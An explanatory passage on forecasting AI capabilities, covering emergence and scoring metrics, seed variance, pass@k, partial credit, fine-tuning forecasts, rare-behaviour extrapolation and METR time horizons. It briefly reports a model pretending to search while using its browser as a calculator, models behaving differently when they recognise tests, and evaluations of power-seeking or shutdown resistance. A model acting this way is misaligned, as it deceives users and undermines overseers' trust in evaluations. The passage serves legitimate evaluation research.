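A year later, the same three researchers and several others found that the Brier score does not make multiple-choice results much easier to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual questions through five families of openly available models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They broke the calculation of a score into steps:

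1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer, out of everything it could write next.
2. Convert the logarithm back into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right answer's share among them.
4. Give one point if the right answer has the largest share, and none otherwise.

After each step, the researchers calculated how strongly the result for each question correlated with the model's training compute. On ARC Challenge, a test of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 after the first step. The second step did not change the ranking of models. After the third step, only 40% of questions were still above 0.75, and the fourth step reduced the correlations further. Replacing the fourth step with the Brier score reduced them little further, but it could not reverse the drop caused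 by the third step. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

Scores become harder to predict at the third step because the calculation starts to include the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. The model is right if it divides the remaining 0.6 equally among the wrong options, giving each 0.2, but wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. A forecaster who predicted the 0.4 perfectly would therefore still not know whether the model would answer correctly.

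Scaling can make accuracy harder to forecast because wrong answers can gain probability along with the right one. A small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.1% and the most likely wrong answer 0.2%, with most of the remaining probability on entirely different continuations. The next model raises the right answer to 1%, exactly as forecast. It answers correctly if the wrong answer has risen to 0.5%, but not if it has risen to 2%. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that right and wrong answers tend to gain probability together as compute grows. But among questions where the right answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

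These variations do not cancel out over a whole test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is competing with the right answer, so a forecaster would need to know the probability of each option on each question. The researchers suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong answer but leave open whether such trends would extrapolate.

The finding applies to single questions, and scores on a whole test can be more regular. Krajewski and colleagues accurately forecast whole-test scores over a short range, but they relied on runs whose scores were already better than guessing.

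### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Parameter count is a poor measure for locating a threshold, since a well-trained small model can score higher than a badly trained large one. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against pre-training loss instead. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores on twelve tasks, whatever their size.

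On eight of the tasks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, models of every size did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, when their scores began to improve. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam benchmark), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues trained 28 of their models, with up to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens each. All 28 finished close to chance on the four harder tasks. A forecaster using only these small runs would have had a good trend for the eight easier tasks but almost no information about when scores on the harder four would start to rise.

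To test whether all-or-nothing scoring caused the turning point, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct answer. The turning point remained. They also tried the Brier score, which did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but this did not mean that the models knew more. A model that knows nothing about the answers has an average Brier score of 1.5 if it puts all its confidence in one of four options at random, and 0.75 if it spreads its confidence evenly, so it can halve its score just by becoming less sure of its guesses. In the experiment, the score was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

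A smooth Brier curve is evidence of growing ability only where it is better than the score from giving every answer equal probability. This comparison is worth making whenever someone uses the Brier score to argue that a jump was an illusion.

Du and colleagues did not rescore the mathematics problems, where requiring a fully correct answer may explain part of the flat stretch. Flat results on a few metrics also do not prove that every possible metric was flat. The loss on correct answers changed early in Wei and colleagues' data, as did the token measurements that Patel and colleagues took from experts' solutions.

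The threshold is also hard to apply to other models. Losses measured on different text are not comparable, so the figure of 2.2 does not apply to a model trained on a different collection. Du and colleagues also warn that larger models may not have further thresholds of this kind.

### Training runs that differ only by chance

Most graphs of scores against model size show one training run at each size. But training involves chance, because developers start from random weights and shuffle the training text. A number called the random seed determines these random choices. Two runs with the same size, data and settings but different seeds usually end with very similar losses. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that two such runs can still produce models with completely different abilities.

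In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models and the average score of those models generally rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

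Random variation between training runs can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a training run has a 10% chance of producing an ability in a small model, 40% in a medium one and 80% in a large one. If a developer trains one model of each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by a success (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 43%). The developer may conclude that the ability requires a large model, although four in ten medium-sized runs would have produced it.

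Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold in the addition experiment when they varied the number of layers. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, the minimum capacity for the task, but most runs succeeded only at a much larger size. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers scored each answer by the model's loss on its worst token, a measure with no cut-off, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split.

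Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers instead reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to random values, using 80 different seeds. They then trained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score from guessing. When the share of questions exceeded 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10% questions.

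The copies in the low group scored zero, which is worse than guessing, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. The split therefore largely reflected whether a copy had learned the format, and only partly what it knew. Even so, the copies fell into the same two groups when measured by their loss on MMLU answers, while their losses on the training text formed a single smooth cluster. A forecaster looking only at the loss on the training text could not have told that the copies differed.

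More capacity can make results less uniform. In an experiment on English grammar, Zhao and colleagues trained models on sentences that fitted both a correct rule for forming questions and a simpler wrong one. Models with three layers applied the rules inconsistently and mostly scored around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some consistently applied the wrong rule and scored zero.

Chance also affects when an ability appears. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models with identical settings. All of them learned to continue a sequence that had occurred earlier in the text, but this took anywhere from 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. Howe could forecast the time for each run from an earlier change inside the model.

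All of these models were tiny by current standards, and resetting two parts of a finished model is not the same as training it from scratch. Nobody knows how often the largest models would split in this way, because developers do not train them dozens of times. The small runs behind a forecast are cheap enough to repeat, so a developer can train several models at each size and extrapolate the share that succeed. This gives a probability that the large model will have the ability, but the developer will train that model only once and could get either result.

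### Does a smoother metric make an ability predictable?

In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer suggests that the 2023 paper's finding may put to rest the worry about larger, unpredictable models with emergent capabilities. The reasoning seems to be that a smoother metric exists, so the ability was predictable all along.

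A smooth curve drawn after a larger model has been tested shows that some measured quantity changed gradually, but a forecaster has to choose that quantity before seeing the model. Edit distance is an obvious choice for arithmetic once somebody has decided to test arithmetic. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei points out that developers train models only to predict the next word, without specifying emergent abilities.

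The forecaster must also convert the smooth quantity into the score that matters, and this conversion can turn small errors into large ones. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake on any step makes the whole job fail. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes the job in 13% of attempts. At 99% it finishes in 37%, and at 99.5% in 61%. If a forecast of 99% per step could be off by one point, it is nearly useless for deciding whether the model will usually succeed. With multiple-choice questions, the conversion also requires the probabilities of the wrong answers, which the forecaster does not have.

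The experiments in the 2023 paper rescored models whose results people already knew. This can explain a jump without showing that anyone could have predicted its timing or size. A backtest, which the paper did not include, is a better way to decide whether an ability was predictable, provided that the forecaster converts the extrapolated smooth metric into an all-or-nothing score before comparing it with the larger models' results. OpenAI passed an even harder test by forecasting GPT-4's coding scores in advance.

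The evidence suggests that jumps have different causes on different tasks. Whole-answer scoring explains much of the jump in arithmetic, which forecasters can address by measuring low success rates or giving partial credit. Whole-answer scoring does not explain the turning points that Du and colleagues found on MMLU and C-Eval, or the split between seeds. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, likewise finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

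### When only complete success counts

Even when the metric fully explains a jump, the jump may be what matters for safety. A program that attacks a computer either gains access or fails, and one wrong memory address can make it fail. Such a program is almost perfect by edit distance, but it does no damage. If the next model gets the address right, the edit distance barely changes, but the attack works.

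The same is true of the ten-token example. When a model improves steadily from 80% to 95% accuracy per token, its success rate on all ten tokens rises from about 11% to about 60%. Calling this jump a mirage is a claim about its cause, but the user's new ability to get the job done is real. A developer who set safeguards based on the earlier 11% would have set them for a much less capable model.

All-or-nothing scores can also understate how useful a model is. An expert may be able to repair an almost correct answer, so a model that scores zero could already be giving real help. Someone who can make many attempts and check the results may need only an occasional success. Whether partial credit measures danger better therefore depends on who is using the model and whether they can recognise and correct its mistakes.

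## Detecting an ability before a model shows it dependably

A model can score zero because it never succeeds at a task, or because it succeeds too rarely for a short test to detect. Evaluators can tell the two apart by running many more attempts, giving partial credit, helping the model past steps where it gets stuck, training it on the task, or looking for changes inside it. Each method can produce a false alarm (a sign of an ability that the model then fails to develop) or a miss (an ability that develops without any earlier sign).

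### How much a score of zero rules out

If a model's n attempts at a task are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n failures and no successes, evaluators can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below roughly 3/n. That upper limit is 1% after 300 failures and about 14% after 20 (the 3/n rule is less accurate for small samples and gives 15%).

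The implications of such a limit for the next model depend on how quickly success rates grow. The tenfold rise in the odds of success with each generation in the table is an illustrative assumption, not a measured rate.

| Generation | Odds of success | Success rate | Chance of no success in 20 attempts | Chance of no success in 600 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 199 | 0.5% | 90% | 5% |
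| Second | 10 to 199 | 4.8% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| Third | 100 to 199 | 33% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Fourth | 1,000 to 199 | 83% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

An evaluator who makes twenty attempts will probably miss the ability in the first generation and may well miss it in the second. Twenty failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 14%, and a tenfold rise in the odds would take that to 62% in the next model. After six hundred failures, the same rise would take the next model to at most about 4.8%, but the one after it could still reach 33%.

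Under the same assumption, an evaluator can work backwards to decide how many attempts to make. To be confident that the next model will succeed less than 10% of the time, the evaluator has to show that the current model's rate is below 1.1%, which takes about 270 failures in a row. A few successes are better than none, but the forecast is still vague. For example, three successes in 600 attempts are consistent with rates from about 0.1% to 1.5%, which become 9% to 60% two generations later.

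### Sampling until the model succeeds

When software can check every answer, a useful measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single task,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model with a success rate of 0.5% has a pass@100 of 39%. Evaluators do not know p, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the standard way of estimating pass@k, showed that putting the observed success rate into this formula gives results that are consistently too low. The paper's solution is to make n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the c successes. The evaluator then calculates how likely a random selection of k of those attempts is to include a success:

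pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one success in 200 attempts, the estimated pass@100 is 50%, compared with 39% from the simpler formula. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the estimate depends on the attempts being independent and on n being reasonably large relative to k.

Evaluators need to calculate pass@k for each benchmark task before averaging. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on one of a hundred tasks and never on the others. Its average success rate is 0.5%, and its pass@100 is about 1%, but calculating pass@100 from the average would give 39%. A forecaster who saw only the average could mistake frequent success on one task for early progress on all of them.

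An evaluator can keep sampling until the model succeeds instead of fixing the number of attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They sample answers until r pass, record the total number of attempts K, and estimate the success rate as r/K. If the second success comes on attempt 400, the estimate is 0.5%. Easy questions take few attempts, which leaves more computing time for hard ones. To limit computation, they set r to 1 or 2 and cap the number of attempts, for example at 100,000.

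Such small values of r make the estimates rough. With r = 1, a lucky success on the second attempt gives an estimate of 50%. The estimates are also biased upward, averaging about 2.7% when the true rate is 0.5%.

Hu and colleagues tested whether these measurements could support a forecast by training two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted a curve to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict how the largest would perform. The curve had the same form as the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding scores, with parameters in place of compute. They fitted each question separately, because success rates on easy questions approach 100% while those on hard ones have barely begun to improve. Where a question had too few successes to fit, they used the model's loss on the correct answer to help estimate the success rate.

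For one series, the predicted score on the HumanEval coding problems was 5.987%, and the true score was 5.990%. Three other predictions missed by 2%, 3% and 19% of the true score. The largest error was on naming films from emoji, where the true score was only 0.26%. These are good forecasts of scores that an ordinary test could easily have recorded as zero, but they extrapolated only a short way, since the largest model used about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest.

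The same researchers also found tasks on which the method would fail. They tried eight tasks that require models to pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On three, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, success rates rose increasingly faster than the fitted formula predicted, so extending the early results would have underestimated later performance. One possible explanation is that a model contains several mechanisms for solving a task, and a better one takes over as the model grows. Curves based on this idea fitted the results well, but the researchers did not check the mechanism or use it to make a forecast.

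False alarms in repeated sampling come from answers that pass for the wrong reason. Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model could name them by accident. For the same reason, PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests, where a model can earn points by guessing. The automatic checker also has to be extremely reliable. If it wrongly accepts one answer in 50,000, a model with no ability will appear to succeed about once in 50,000 attempts.

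### Credit for part of a task

Making hundreds of attempts is practical for a short program but expensive for a task that takes an agent several hours. Evaluators can get more information from each attempt by recording how far the agent got. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, averages 27 checkpoints per task. With pass/fail scoring, an agent that did nothing useful would get the same zero as one that finished nearly everything but missed a final verification step. The benchmark compares the computer's final state with all the checkpoints, in any order, so agents can take different routes.

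Cybersecurity tests often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hidden piece of text proves that the attacker got in. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) divides these challenges into milestones taken from published solutions, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining initial access, and counts how many the agent reaches. *Cybench* (2024) instead asks the agent a series of questions, such as which file contains a particular weakness. The agent earns partial credit for correct answers, but the questions also guide it, so the results are not directly comparable with those from unguided attempts.

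Milestones can also help estimate a success rate that is too low to measure directly. In a hypothetical task with five steps, a model completes the first step in 80% of attempts that reach it, and the next four in 60%, 50%, 20% and 10%. Its overall success rate is the product of these rates, about 0.5%. In 100 attempts, about five would reach the last step and most likely none would finish. But if the evaluator set up the situation just before the last step and started 100 attempts from there, about ten should succeed. Getting ten successes from the beginning would take about 2,000 attempts.

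The breakdown also helps with forecasting because it shows which steps hold the model back. If the next model completes each of the last two steps 60% of the time and is no better at the others, its overall success rate will be 8.6%. This calculation assumes that a model does as well from a prepared starting point as from one it reached itself. In a real attempt, it may have made a mistake that only matters later, or learned something useful on the way.

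Partial credit overstates how close a model is to success when most of the steps are easy and the model cannot do the last one. An agent that reaches 26 of 27 checkpoints may look one small improvement away from success when it is not. Partial credit can also understate a model's progress when the model takes a route that nobody listed, because it earns little credit until it finishes. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* largely avoids this second problem by using only challenges with a single solution path, but most real tasks have several.

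### How much help a model needs

Another way to measure progress short of complete success is to count how much help a model needs to finish a task. *EscapeBench* (2024), a test based on escape-room games, gives a stuck agent the location and action of the first step it has not completed. The number of hints then serves as a score. If three successive models needed ten, four and one hints, a forecaster would have a trend even though all three had an unaided success rate of zero.

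Comparing a model's results with and without help shows how much it depends on that help. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested models on puzzles written by people, some with the author's hints. Removing the hints reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 55.3% to 44.7% and Claude Opus 5.5's from 50.0% to 35.0%. As a check, the researchers ran the puzzles without hints twice, and the scores changed by less than 1.5 points. The effect was larger on puzzles with at least two hints, but there were fewer than twenty of these, so Sol's drop of 23.5 points represented only four puzzles.

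A small amount of information can greatly improve an agent's results. *Memphis* (2026) describes a simulated project in which an agent has to get lamps made. One hint about where to buy parts, who could wire them and what would work as a stand raised the average result from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial. The agent could do most of the work once it had this information, so its unaided score was a poor guide to what a better-informed user, or a later model that found the suppliers itself, could achieve.

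In other cases, helping a model reveals a second obstacle. *InnovatorBench* (2025) gave agents complete solutions to AI research problems. Their scores improved noticeably on tasks that required new ideas, such as designing a reward for training a model, but weak coding still prevented them from carrying out the solutions properly. A model with better ideas but equally weak coding would run into the same obstacle, so a forecaster should also track progress in coding.

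The amount of help a model needs is not always a reliable measure of how close it is to having an ability, because a model that succeeds with some help can fail with more. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave models increasingly long parts of a written chain of reasoning. On 68–75% of problems, success at one length did not guarantee success at the next, because extra steps could distract the model. Evaluators therefore need to test several amounts of help, with repeated attempts at each, instead of stopping at the first success. They can miss an ability if a hint distracts the model or addresses the wrong obstacle. They can also credit a model with an ability it lacks if the hint gives away the hard part and the model only has to follow instructions.

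### Training a weaker model on the task

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, can produce an ability in a model that is too weak to show it from a prompt alone. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect to forecast when larger models will succeed without the extra training. With more examples, weaker models start to succeed. The researchers measure how capable a model must be to start succeeding with several amounts of data, then extrapolate back to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt.

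They describe scores on a task with a flat line followed by a rising one:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's pre-training loss, B its score before the ability appears, and A the steepness of the rise. E is the loss at which scores start to rise, so a higher E means that weaker models can succeed. A second formula, which the researchers call an emergence law, describes how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples D:

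E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from fitting both formulas together to all the fine-tuning results. If α is 1, and scores start to rise at a loss of 2.20 with 10,000 fine-tuning examples and 2.10 with 1,000, the formula predicts that a model with only five examples in its prompt will start to succeed at a loss of about 1.87. Results from small amounts of fine-tuning data are especially informative because they are closest to this few-example case.

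Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the law to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, which scored close to chance, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The four tests were MMLU, the GSM8K mathematics problems, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, in which a model judges whether sentences are grammatical. On all four, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss.

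They then left out the later versions of the small model to see how early a forecast could succeed. The earliest successful forecasts came from models with less compute than the first model to succeed on each benchmark: 4.3 times less on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

These distances are useful but short. The researchers also set a generous margin, counting any prediction within 0.1 of the true loss as a success. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' original formula, a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens would need about six times the compute to lower its loss by 0.1. The comparison is rough because the two sets of losses come from different text. Many of the predictions were well within the margin, but one that barely passed could have been off by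 more than the distance it covered.

The researchers also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's three Llama 2 models solved 0.04%, 0.04% and 0.16% of them. After fine-tuning all three, the researchers predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters (range 250 billion to 500 billion). No Llama 2 model of that size exists, so the prediction remains untested.

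Fine-tuning can give a false alarm by teaching a shortcut. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer in the training examples scores 2.6%, and the researchers added a term to their formula to account for such gains. A false alarm would be more serious if fine-tuning taught an ability that general training never would. The method is more likely to miss abilities that combine many skills, because a few hundred examples may not be enough to teach them. It also needs a set of good examples, and to test for a dangerous ability, the developer has to train a model specifically to be dangerous.

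### Outputs too rare to appear in a test

Evaluators face a forecasting problem even with a finished model, because users will send it far more queries than testers did. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, but a test of a thousand such queries would almost certainly produce none.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests to larger numbers of queries. For each query they measure an elicitation probability, the share of the model's possible answers that show the behaviour of interest. They then look only at the most dangerous queries, using extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, their formula is

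−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−s)

where c and s are positive constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The negative logarithms are 6.9 and 4.6, so each tenfold increase in queries reduces the value by a third. The formula then predicts 4.6% for one query in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000.

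The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all designed to elicit instructions for making it. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability that any single query would elicit the instructions in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some of the other forecasts were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

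In a more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the most effective query would work in more than half of attempts. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, with up to 100,000 different sets of instructions. Those answers may not match what a model would do in practice.

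The main forecasts were too low (a miss) 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that used all the queries instead of the highest ten. When forecasts were too high (a false alarm), the errors tended to grow as the method extrapolated further. The method assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, so it does not cover attackers who learn from their failures. The tests also extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many queries, whereas a popular model may receive billions a day.

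OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem with much larger samples of real use. The researchers take conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share that fail is the forecast for the released model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

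When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. In the categories where a comparison was possible, it was 92% accurate, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It did better mainly when rates had changed substantially, and those changes matter most for a release decision.

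The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

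Models often recognise ordinary tests and may behave differently in them, so another advantage of simulated conversations is that they are harder to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

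Simulation can measure common problems directly, but rare ones may not appear in it, so Jones and colleagues estimate those by extrapolation. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If that simulation finds no failures, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of three failures per million conversations.

### Changes inside the model

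The methods above rely on what a model writes or on the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. An ability may depend on an internal mechanism that starts to form before the ability appears. Researchers who know what to look for can monitor that mechanism during training and forecast when the ability will appear.

Howe did this for the 30 small models that learned to continue a repeated sequence. After reading "A B", a model with this ability should predict "B" the next time it reads "A". This depends on attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use in a prediction. One head has to learn to look at the previous token before another, called an induction head, can use that information to find the match. The first head appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, and runs in which it appeared earlier also tended to gain the ability earlier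 (a rank correlation of 0.977).

Training loss predicted the order equally well, but with a median warning of only 50 steps. The models' small early gains at continuing sequences were unrelated to when the jump came, so partial success does not always help predict when a jump will come.

Howe used half the runs to calculate a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and the interval contained the true time in all 15 of the other runs. With the rule fixed in advance, the forecast was right for all 10 runs of a wider model and for 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

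To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not gain the ability, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The signal produced no false alarms at first, so Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. The signal then gave a false alarm in all 10 runs. These false alarms disappeared when Howe also required early signs of the ability in the model's behaviour. The combined signal gave no false alarms in 33 runs across both kinds of language, though by the 3/n rule the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

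The delay of 975 steps depended on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, the delay became 2.27 times longer. A ratio worked better, because the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the signal appeared. In all five runs with a new learning rate, the ability appeared within an interval based on this ratio.

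These are real forecasts with measured error rates, but the case was very favourable. The models had at most two layers, and all the training fitted on one consumer graphics card. Researchers already knew the mechanism behind the ability, whereas for most dangerous abilities nobody knows what the early signal would be. If a large model acquired the ability through a different mechanism, the monitor would miss it. Howe found the same order of events in public models with up to about 1 billion parameters, but there were too few comparable runs of those models to test the forecasts. A developer training one very large model also has no blocked runs for measuring false alarms.

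Most other evidence for internal warning signs comes from looking back at finished training runs, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally. In one well-known experiment, small models memorised arithmetic problems and only much later began to solve new ones. The mechanism for solving new problems had grown gradually while scores on them were flat. But the researchers knew what to measure because they had already analysed the finished mechanism, and a forecaster waiting for a new ability would not have a finished mechanism to analyse.

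## From occasional success to reliable success

An early success shows that a model can do a task, but many uses, and some dangers, require it to succeed nearly every time. METR's time horizon gives forecasters a way to estimate the delay between occasional and reliable success, because it relates a model's success rate to the length of the task. If horizons grow at a known rate, a forecaster can calculate when models will succeed in 80% or 99% of attempts at a task they now complete half the time. The 80% estimate has a fair amount of data behind it, but the 99% estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

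### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) calculated the first time horizons from 170 tasks scored by software, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four files. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (about 9 minutes) and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (about 8 hours). The remaining seven are machine learning research problems with a fixed length of 8 hours.

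METR first times professionals on the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and work under much the same conditions as the AI agents. In the first study, they made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For two successes of 1 hour and 4 hours, that is 2 hours (the square root of 1 × 4), compared with an ordinary average of 2.5. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves. The calculation excludes failed attempts, even though people often failed more than half the time on the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that they underestimated the lengths of these longer tasks, which would mean they also underestimated the models' horizons.

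The model then makes several attempts at each task, using tools for running code. Kwa and colleagues ran about eight attempts per task. METR now runs six, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current estimates. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, an attempt succeeds when it reaches a threshold based on human performance.

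Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

success rate = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, β is the slope, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the success rate is 50%. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the successes and failures, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large group of similar ones. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the success rate on the same curve is 80%.

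An 11-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are also those of capable newcomers. In a small test on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

### The distance from 50% to 80% and 99%

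The ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the slope. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks. The slope is measured in natural log-odds per doubling of task length, so each doubling divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. At that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

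To find the horizon for another success rate q, a forecaster sets the curve equal to q and solves for the length:

doublings between the two horizons = ln(q / (1 − q)) / β

An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. Dividing ln 4 by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about one fifth of the 50% horizon. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, which gives 7.7 doublings and a horizon about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. The 80% estimate agrees with Kwa and colleagues' measurements, in which 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

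The number of doublings also determines how long higher reliability will take. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the 80% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon in about 8 months, and the 99% horizon will reach it in about 28 months. For tasks of a fixed length, the odds of success rise about sevenfold a year. If models complete 5% of such tasks today, they would complete 28% after one year, 74% after two and 95% after three.

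All of this assumes the slope stays at 0.6. With a slope of 0.25, the 80% horizon would be nearly 50 times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR leaves out benchmarks on which most models have slopes below 0.25, because human time then predicts success too weakly for a horizon to be meaningful. For example, models answer questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones.

### A constant chance of failure

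The logistic curve describes how success falls with length but does not explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose a task consists of many steps, all of which the model has to get right, and the model has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work. Its success rate then falls in the same way as the radioactivity of a decaying element:

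success rate = 2^(−t / h)

The 50% horizon is the model's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a model that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32), the 90% horizon about one seventh, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth.

Ord compared this curve with METR's results for six models and judged that it fitted about as well as the logistic, with one adjustable number per model instead of two. It did not fit the human results. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so at a constant failure rate they would have succeeded on about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, or that combining people of different ability may have distorted the curve.

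Ord later abandoned the constant rate for AI agents too. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026, accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve:

success rate = 2^(−(t / h)^s)

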